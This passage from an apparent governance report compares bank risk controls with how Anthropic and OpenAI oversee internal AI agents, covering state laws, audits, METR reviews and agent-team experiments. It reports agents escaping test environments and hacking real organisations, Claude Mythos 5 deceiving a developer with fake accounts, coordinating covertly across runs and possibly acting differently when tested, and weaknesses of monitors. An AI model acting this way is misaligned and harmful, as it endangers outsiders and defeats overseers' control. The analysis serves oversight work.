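California deals with internal use more directly than the EU does. Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's collection of AI laws, a large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it uses a model extensively internally, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Illinois has the same duties. The lab with the agent that edits training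 code could therefore have to report on that agent even if the lab never sold the model.

California and Illinois require developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. Developers must report a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk materialises. The only category that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's network and did little damage, the incident might fall outside all of these categories, although signatories of the EU Code would probably have to report it as a cyberattack.

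SB 53 also gives directors a source of information other than senior managers. Large developers must let staff who work on these risks report a serious danger anonymously. Every quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The board hears about a danger this way only if someone reports it, so this channel cannot replace an auditor who looks for problems.

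### Outside audits in Illinois

Lawmakers in California considered outside audits before Illinois adopted them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits, but only from 2030, so that the small auditing industry had time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates also wanted audits in New York, but neither California's nor New York's final law included them.

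Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement the IMF criticised in Switzerland's bank supervision. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

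The report must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for them. The auditor therefore has to consider both whether the developer has named an executive and whether that executive has any power.

### Can the challenger stop anything?

A developer could satisfy most of these rules and still leave its chief risk officer unable to stop a dangerous agent. Suppose the head of research wants to let the developer's agent change training code without a person's approval. The chief risk officer objects because he thinks the agent could weaken the next model's safeguards. The Code allows the developer to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, but does not specify who decides whether it is. If the developer's framework gives that decision to the head of research, he can go ahead despite the objection.

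HBOS would probably have met the Code's requirements on roles. Its divisional heads owned the risks, its group risk director did not run a lending business, and it had both an internal audit department and an audit committee. Yet Group Risk had no veto. HBOS might have failed the Code's requirement for adequate resources, but more staff would only have improved Group Risk's advice, which the divisions could still have ignored.

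The California law has a similar weakness. The Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in a later analysis that the bill set no particular standards and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and finds only partial or vague alignment.

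SB 53 does make a developer's promises enforceable. If the framework gave the chief risk officer a veto and the head of research ignored it, the state could seek a penalty. But the state couldn't penalise a developer for overruling its risk officer if the framework included no veto, so developers' lawyers have a reason to keep frameworks vague. The $1 million penalty is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

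Writing a veto into law carries risks. A head of research may take less care if he expects the risk officer to catch every danger. A chief risk officer who answers for every disaster but not for lost sales may refuse too much. Developers are also organised differently, so a detailed rule could suit some of them badly.

A temporary stop would meet most of these concerns. The chief risk officer could pause the agent's new permission until a board committee decided, within a few days, whether to restore it. The head of research would still own the risk, but he would have to persuade the committee. The board should also have to approve any dismissal of the chief risk officer or cut to her pay, or management could get around the power by replacing her. Nothing in the EU Code or the state laws prevents a developer from adopting such a rule now, and under SB 53 the rule would become binding once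 the developer put it in its framework.

The Illinois auditors could check whether a power like this exists in practice. They could ask for every objection the chief risk officer raised during the year and what happened to each agent or model afterwards. If she raised 12 and management overruled them all, she has little power. If she raised none, the auditors would have to interview her staff, because the company may have been careful or the staff may have given up objecting. They could also ask her to pause a harmless internal agent without warning and time how long it takes to stop.

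## Anthropic and OpenAI: who sets, challenges and checks agent controls

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish policies that name who decides whether a model is safe enough to use, and both use agents in their own work. In 2026 both disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, which makes it possible to compare the policies with what happened.

### Who decides at Anthropic

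The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect in July. One employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is in charge of carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources, and makes judgement calls on what the policy means.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Its own experts assess the risks and write a draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make the final decision on any plans that depend on it. They then send the report, their decision and the colleagues' comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose directors.

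Since both people have to approve, the officer can presumably block a decision by refusing to sign, a power Group Risk lacked at HBOS. But the policy has no procedure for disagreements between them and no rule keeping the officer independent of the chief executive or the research department. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Anyone who holds both jobs has to judge risks that his own researchers create.

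GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes one special case in which the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report themselves. They must do so when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk other developers' models already create. An extra check is sensible here, because a company under competitive pressure can nearly always make that argument. However, the check applies only if the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, and the officer interprets the policy.

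Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The company now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to do the latter alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but the change makes the officer's job harder, because it is easier to refuse to sign when the company has broken a written limit than when the officer doubts a safety argument that the chief executive accepts.

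*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute over this change. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed it among his criticisms of Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended it as necessary flexibility.

### The risk report's authors and its critics

Anthropic practised writing these reports in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's misaligned models to be very low but "not fully negligible". (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.) The company also published a review of the report by two named colleagues and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The colleagues' review is the kind of evidence of challenge that the Basel Committee expects from a bank's second line.

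Under the current policy, colleagues' comments go to the board and the trust, so directors can see that someone disagreed, which HBOS's non-executives often could not. But the report does not have to answer the comments, and a critic cannot delay approval.

Fewer employees can now criticise the whole report. In July Anthropic stopped promising the full text to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised it to at least 200 people. The company said that, as it grew, some information relevant to its risks had become too sensitive to share widely. Other staff see a version with a few redactions. Anyone can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, including to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and the board hears about these reports every quarter.

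In a section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), Claude, the company's own AI model, reviews the assessment of misalignment risk. Claude may well find mistakes that people missed, but it cannot independently review a report on whether Claude is safe.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in the classifiers that guard against help with chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists further failures that Anthropic reported, including a case in which unrestricted agents had unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Few companies would publish this much about their own mistakes. Still, staff had relied on an incomplete safeguard for most of a year, much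 as Citigroup's monitoring teams relied on a control that a software bug had switched off.

### Controls on Anthropic's own agents

The Risk Report describes several of Anthropic's controls on internal agents. Anthropic reviews a model before employees use it. Sandboxes limit what an agent can reach, classifiers block some actions, and code changes require review. An automated system also searches records of the agents' work for signs of trouble. This monitoring is "asynchronous", so it usually finds a problem after the agent has acted.

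The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the policy as a whole, but the policy does not name an owner for each of these controls. For example, a research team might want an agent to restart failed training runs overnight and change their settings without asking anyone. The agent would need wider permissions, and the policy does not specify whether the team can grant them itself.

The change might also stay out of Anthropic's public reports for months. The company has to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed, but giving a familiar model a new permission may not trigger this requirement. If it doesn't, the next Risk Report could be up to six months away, and Anthropic would include the permission only if it thought the change noteworthy.

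Calvin also complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from the scaling policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. Anthropic wrote the framework to comply with California's SB 53, under which the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own promises. If Calvin is right, California could do little about an internal agent with excessive permissions unless the company had broken one of the law's other rules.

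### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI assigned similar duties in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can accept or reject it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

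Like Group Risk at HBOS, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can advise but not veto. The board committee is an improvement on HBOS, but it can intervene only if it knows there is something to stop. At both HBOS and Credit Suisse, disagreements seldom reached directors in time. OpenAI could reduce this danger by sending the committee the group's written reasons whenever the leadership rejects the group's advice, before anyone acts on the rejection.

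Anthropic and OpenAI have given their risk staff different kinds of independence. Anthropic's officer can refuse to approve a decision, but he shares responsibility for every decision he approves, so someone else should judge later whether it was right. OpenAI's advisers are freer to criticise a decision because they did not make it, but they cannot stop it. A company could have both advantages by letting one person block decisions and having another check them afterwards.

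The framework is less useful for agents that work only inside OpenAI. Models that reach its "High" capability level must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and models at the "Critical" level also need them during development. These rules cover models and don't assign ownership of an internal coding agent's permissions, which could belong to the team that uses it, the security department or the team that built it. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its advisers, like Anthropic's officer, work to a standard that depends partly on what competitors do.

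David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the agent incidents. OpenAI's report of a slowdown is consistent with its reply, but both statements come from OpenAI.

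When someone who leads the writing of safety reports resigns, the board's committee should interview them without managers present. That person has to gather evidence from many teams and is well placed to notice what those teams would prefer to leave out. One resignation can't prove that a company's culture is broken, but HBOS lost its best risk staff almost three years before it needed emergency funding.

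### METR's review of the August report

In the August Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low as of July 2026. It engaged METR to review that part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

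Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. A bank's auditor might similarly report that a new trader is unlikely to lose much money because he doesn't yet know how to place a large order. The board would learn that the bank is safe for now but very little about its trading limits, and it would need a new report once the trader had gained experience. Anthropic will likewise need a better argument as its models become more capable.

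METR was much more critical of the argument than of the conclusion. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold these examples, but people who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

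After Anthropic gave feedback on a draft, METR made minor changes to the wording and improved part of its method, but changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic had made a more substantial response to the limits of such reviews five days before publication, when it announced that METR staff would get far more access.

### What a reviewer chosen by the company can establish

The October review tested whether Anthropic's argument held together on the evidence the company presented, which is more than HBOS's auditors did with its loans. But the reviewers would probably miss anything important the company left out, just as a loan auditor who reads only the bank's memo about a borrower, and not the borrower's accounts, would probably miss a debt the memo omits.

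Anthropic also has a third party assess, about once a year, whether it followed the main procedural commitments in its scaling policy. This review does not focus on "substantive outcomes". In 2024, Anthropic looked back at its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. A reviewer could catch the delay by checking dates, but would have to understand the tests to notice the missing techniques. Those omissions could make a model look safer than it is.

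Another weakness is that Anthropic chooses its reviewers, though it has somewhat limited that choice. Since April 2026 the trust has had to approve the reviewers, and it can request a review itself. Reviewing organisations may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the reviews may not be relatives, partners or housemates of its employees.

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

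The objection about authority is the strongest. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank does not choose its supervisor and cannot veto the supervisor's findings. Anthropic chose METR and had the right to veto the October review. It did not veto or redact anything, and the review contained severe criticism, so METR was evidently not writing to please Anthropic. But the public would not necessarily know if a company had vetoed a review.

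METR has had some influence without formal power. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Publication gives a reviewer some of the standing that a veto would. At HBOS, by contrast, the divisions could ignore Group Risk without anyone outside the bank hearing about it.

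### More access and more redactions

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR on 15 October. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received office space at Anthropic and access to its internal tools, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions.

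The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This is better than a veto because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

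In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Disagreements over thresholds matter because Anthropic itself decides whether its models have crossed them. Its policy requires a full outside review when the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits important information. GovAI calls that threshold "a very high bar". The trust can also require a review of all or part of a report, but that review may be private. METR's reviews so far depended on Anthropic's willingness to have them, unless the trust asked for them.

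Evaluators can learn more by testing a control than by reading about it. A researcher from the nonprofit METR has tested Anthropic's monitoring of agents from inside the company, according to a METR progress report (2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot, which assessed the risks of misaligned agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Reviewing several companies over the same period makes it harder for any one of them to choose flattering questions, although each still decides whether to take part.

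Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that anyone can yet "audit" a claim that risk is low. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies also do not make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly prove false. On that view, METR's judgement that the risk was low is an informed opinion, and other experts could reasonably disagree.

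The objection applies less to narrower claims about runtime controls. An auditor can check whether an agent in a test environment can reach the internet, or how long staff take to answer an alert. These checks would have been useful at both companies in 2026, though they would not establish whether a model is misaligned.

### Anthropic's test environments

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the released versions' cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

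The partner built the tests, but Anthropic was responsible for containing its own models, just as a company that buys an agent from a supplier still owns the risk. The statement that Claude had no connection was only text, like the freeze that Jason Lemkin typed to Replit's agent, and had no effect on what the software allowed. Before starting each test, Anthropic or its partner could have tried to open an outside website from the test environment and refused to run the test if the page loaded.

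Nobody noticed the break-ins when they happened. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting material to share with METR, staff found records that the search had missed, including evidence of a fourth incident in January. METR had not yet examined anything, but Anthropic had looked again because it was preparing to show the records to an outsider.

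Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Using AI was reasonable because no team of people could read 9.2 million records, but it meant that a Claude model judged whether other Claude models had misbehaved. Finding the four known incidents is also weak evidence that the search would catch others. A method that catches half of all serious incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and the people who designed this search already knew about those four. An auditor could better estimate the share of incidents the search catches by hiding invented ones among the records and counting how many it finds.

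Outside testers can also fail to contain the models they test. During a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to deceive a real software developer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found this model the most aggressive of those tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. If Anthropic had been the only judge, the public might have heard only one explanation.

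Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents resembled Amazon's account of Kiro. In a letter to Congress that Calvin criticised, the company wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence that the models had misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei accepted the company could have handled the letter better. The configuration mistake explains how Claude reached the internet but not why it broke into the systems it found there, and a company that considered only the mistake would have no reason to re-examine the model.

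### OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI's agents also got out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say agents began to escape within OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and started hacking other companies in July. By their account, OpenAI disclosed only part of this at the end of July, and a METR investigation in August showed that the events were much worse than the first announcements implied. The three writers campaign against building superhuman AI, so they have a reason to stress the worst details, but OpenAI has disclosed the escapes and the hacking itself.

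If their dates are right, about two months passed between the first escape and the first attack on another company. If nobody at OpenAI noticed during that time, the company needs better monitoring. If someone noticed and the company did not contain the agents, the failure is closer to Credit Suisse's, where staff could see the danger, and OpenAI needs someone who can shut down a test without waiting for the team that runs it.

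Anthropic's problem in the four incidents was detection, because it learned of them only by searching old records. Giving the Responsible Scaling Officer more power would not have helped him stop tests he had no reason to think were dangerous.

### The European Commission's inquiries

By mid-October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

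The Commission may not have the power to act. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the law would apply to a model on sale in the EU but might not apply to its developer's tests, even when an agent in a test attacks a real company. The argument against this reading is that a research exemption makes most sense when the research stays inside the laboratory.

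Even if the Commission has the power, it would be investigating months after the damage. Unlike METR, though, it could demand evidence that a company would rather not provide. It could also ask both companies who was responsible for each test environment and when that person first knew of a problem.

### The two labs and the three lines

| Task | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Question the assessment of a model's risks | Colleagues who comment on the draft, and sometimes outside reviewers | The Safety Advisory Group |
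| Decide | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates |
| Stop a decision from above | The board and the trust, whose approval some Risk Reports need | The board, including its Safety and Security Committee |
| Check afterwards | METR and other outside evaluators, plus a yearly procedural review | METR, in its four-company pilot and its investigation of the summer's incidents |

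The first line is the most skilled at both companies, because the people who build the models are also among the few who understand how an agent might get around a control. Neither company is likely to have the banks' skills gap, but the safety researchers at each may have helped to build what they are judging.

Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, including the section on how well the monitoring works. If the same researchers designed the monitoring, they are assessing their own work, which is a problem even if they are honest. METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which is a reason to take this problem seriously. OpenAI's advisers face the same problem if they run the teams that build the safeguards. Either company could bar people who built a control from writing its assessment, but let them correct factual errors in a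 draft.

Both companies have a second line, but it is hard to separate from the management it is meant to challenge. Anthropic's officer makes decisions together with the chief executive and needs the board's protection from dismissal. OpenAI's group gives advice that the chief executive can reject, and it needs the power to pause a decision.

Neither company's policy provides for the third line, internal auditors who report to the board. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but does not say that the reviewers must be independent of management. This may partly change because Anthropic, as Mowshowitz notes, has filed to sell shares to the public, and companies listed in the US must have an audit committee. But such committees mostly oversee financial reporting, so Anthropic's board would have to decide to extend the committee's work to agents.

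METR fills some of the gap, and has more expertise than most internal auditors would. But it sees only what its agreements allow, and six people cannot check every test environment at a company that produces hundreds of millions of records. An internal auditor could test some of them without being an expert on misalignment. She could pick 30 environments that were supposed to be sealed, have an engineer from another department try to reach the internet from each, and tell the board the same day if any of them connected.

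## What the cases share and where they differ

The failures at the banks, Amazon and the AI developers had different immediate causes, from bad property loans to a test environment accidentally left open to the internet. But a few gaps in the division of duties appear in several cases.

### Six recurring gaps

| Gap | How it arises | Where it appeared | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A check that each function leaves to another | Each function sets the scope of its own work and assumes others cover the rest | HBOS, and possibly Amazon | Name one person for each check |
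| A limit without an enforcer | Nobody connects the limit to the software, or only people who profit from the activity can enforce it | Knight, Credit Suisse, Replit | Make the software refuse the action |
| An exception without an expiry date | Keeping the exception takes no effort, while ending it means an argument | Credit Suisse, Citigroup | End it automatically unless someone outside the team renews it |
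| A challenger without skill, standing or information | The company creates the post without giving it what it needs | HBOS, Société Générale, Credit Suisse | Supply whichever is missing |
| An auditor or reviewer who tests procedure only | Signatures are easier to check than decisions | HBOS, Knight | Decide a sample of cases again, or feed the system deliberate errors |
| A boundary between companies that no one owns | Each company relies on the other to contain the agent | Anthropic's test environments, Replit | Put the duty in the contract and test it before use |

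Most of the failures involved more than one gap, and fixing one does little to fix another. Credit Suisse's auditors found the backlog of breaches, so the bank needed someone who had to act on their findings more than it needed better auditors. Anthropic's staff could have stopped the tests in which Claude broke into other systems, but they didn't know anything was wrong.

Challengers can be weak for different reasons. Group Risk at HBOS mainly lacked standing, Credit Suisse's credit risk department lacked information about the cost of dynamic margin, and the control staff at Société Générale lacked skill. Hiring more risk officers would have helped only Société Générale, and only if the new staff understood trading. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers also need the practical capacity to act. That would include enough time for each case.

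Many organisations seem to test only the procedures around their AI. *AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) reports that most organisations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works. Internal auditors often find errors in AI output, but only after it has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

Companies may also have a reason to leave gaps open. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that better governance produces more detailed evidence, which can make the company easier to hold liable. Two companies that share an agent could each prefer not to record who was supposed to contain it.

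Because this list comes from known failures, it can't show how common each gap is.

### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Psychologists studied it in bystanders to emergencies in the 1960s, and critics of the three lines model think it happens in banks. Researchers can test for it in teams of AI agents by reorganising them, which they can't do with banks.

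*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents on the same jobs. In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. That budget pays for treating only 14 patients, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

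In the team, a manager agent split the program into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company therefore can't assume that a model that works safely in a team on one task will do so on another.

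To find out why the teams did worse, the researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it miss patients and tried to fix it. It had to support each answer with a quotation. On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than the single agent. Some agents that saw the harm said another agent should fix it, argued that it did not need fixing, or ignored it.

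Across all five models, the single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the teams' programs. After the researchers adjusted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, the difference fell to 4 points, so these behaviours accounted for 84% of it. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation for the sepsis gap but a weak one for the news gap. Even the 84% doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the sepsis gap, because the researchers chose how to organise the agents but only observed whether they ran tests.

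### Why a named safety lead helped

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several ways to make the teams safer. The table shows the average gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points, for the arrangements they analysed in most detail.

| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught | Less misinformation recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
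| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the whole program's safety and let it change any file, including the other agents' work. The safety document was a specification that the manager shared with every coder before work began. Only the combination was reliable, and even that closed only part of the news gap for one model.

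Mutual critique did not reliably help. The researchers had coders review one another's work, used separate reviewers, and had the manager review everything. A coder could not finish until its reviewer approved. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not make the results reliable, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

The lead probably helped because it was responsible for checking the finished program and was allowed to repair any part of it. A reviewer could send back one agent's work but was not responsible for the final result. If all eight coders are responsible for the whole program, each can leave the final test to the others. The document also seems to have helped, but it did not lead agents to test more, so the researchers infer that it made them more cautious when writing their own parts.

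The safety lead is a first-line owner because it changes the program itself, so the experiment supports naming one owner for the whole system more than it supports independent challenge. The reviewers were closer to a second line. Their power to reject work was not enough, so a bank whose risk function can veto individual trades may also need someone to judge the whole portfolio.

A third set of tasks provides some evidence that independent challenge helps. Teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and the researchers added an ethics lead that had authority over the team but was outside the normal chain of delegation. With Claude Opus 4.1, this lead alone raised the team's ethics score above the single agent's.

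These results are limited because all the agents were Claude models, Claude models also judged the transcripts and proposals, and an Anthropic programme supported the work. The researchers also used the single agent as their standard of good behaviour, but a higher safety score is not always better. For example, a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis but cost $4,000 a patient.

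Companies may use teams of agents despite the danger, because teams can meet business goals better than single agents do. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found this on 12 tasks.

### Do people behave the same way?

An AI agent has no bonus to protect and no manager who might dismiss it. Srinivasan and colleagues think their agents stayed within their assigned tasks partly because developers train them to follow instructions closely. A risk officer may stay silent for quite different reasons, so the size of the effect in AI teams is no guide to its size in a bank. But the experiment shows that the way someone divides the work can create a gap even without greed or fear.

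Studies of people suggest something similar. Maryland Smith Research (2019) describes a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, followed by experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. People were less willing to speak up about a problem when they believed colleagues also knew about it. This held after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. An anonymous reporting channel may therefore not be enough, and a company should also make reporting someone's job.

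A second check can still be worth having. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search images for rare targets, much as doctors read breast scans. Some worked alone and others in pairs, one after the other. The second person in a pair spent less time searching than the first if they could see the first person's marks. There was no sign that either person reduced their effort when the marks were hidden. Pairs found more targets than people working alone, whether or not the second person could see the marks.

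Cymek also explains the limit on what extra checkers could achieve. If one person finds 70% of the targets, two equally skilled people working completely independently would find 91%, and three would find 97.3%. Real checkers are rarely that independent. In an earlier study, pairs monitoring a simulated chemical plant together checked no more of its automated decisions than one person working alone.

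Adding checkers can catch more errors overall even if each person then makes less effort, which partly answers the objection that when several people are in charge, nobody is. A risk officer should record her own view of a case before she sees the business's answer, because knowing the answer makes it easier to look less carefully.

### What is different about agents

A bank's lending committee can discuss each large loan, but an agent can take thousands of actions a day. Bain, a consultancy, argues that no supervisor can review that many. As in automated trading, most challenge therefore has to happen before launch, or afterwards by reviewing a sample of actions.

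Agents also change after approval, sometimes because a supplier has updated a model or tool without telling the company. A control owner at a bank mostly has to watch for changes made by colleagues, but an agent's owner also has to watch for changes made by suppliers.

The harm from an agent may also fall on outsiders. Credit Suisse and Knight bore most of their own losses, which gave their boards a strong reason to want working limits, but taxpayers had to help rescue HBOS. An agent can harm someone with no connection to the company, like the software developer whom Claude Mythos 5 deceived during a test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that copies of this model also used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. A board that sets its risk appetite only in terms of the company's own money could approve an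 agent that costs the company little but endangers other people.

Agents increasingly work with agents from other companies. The Australian government commissioned a framework for this, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026). Anita Srinivasan (2026), a lawyer, argues that emerging liability rules assume a single agent, although agents already delegate work to agents that other companies built.

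Suppose a phone company's agent asks a delivery firm's agent to replace a customer's handset, and the handset goes to her old address. Both agents may have followed their policies, the first by sending the address on file and the second by using the address it received. Each company's three lines of defence could check its own agent and find nothing wrong. The two companies need to agree on who confirms the address, and one of them needs to test the whole process.

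### When AI systems monitor agents

Agents do so much work that companies often use other AI systems to monitor it. The three lines model relies on independence, and an AI monitor can lack it in two ways. The team that runs the agent may also run the monitor and be able to turn down its sensitivity. The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent. Moving the monitor to the compliance department solves only the first problem.

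Studies of AI "judges", models that assess other models' answers, suggest that the second problem is serious. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Even a correlation this low makes a panel worth fewer independent judges than it contains. The usual estimate of that number is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. For this panel it is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5.

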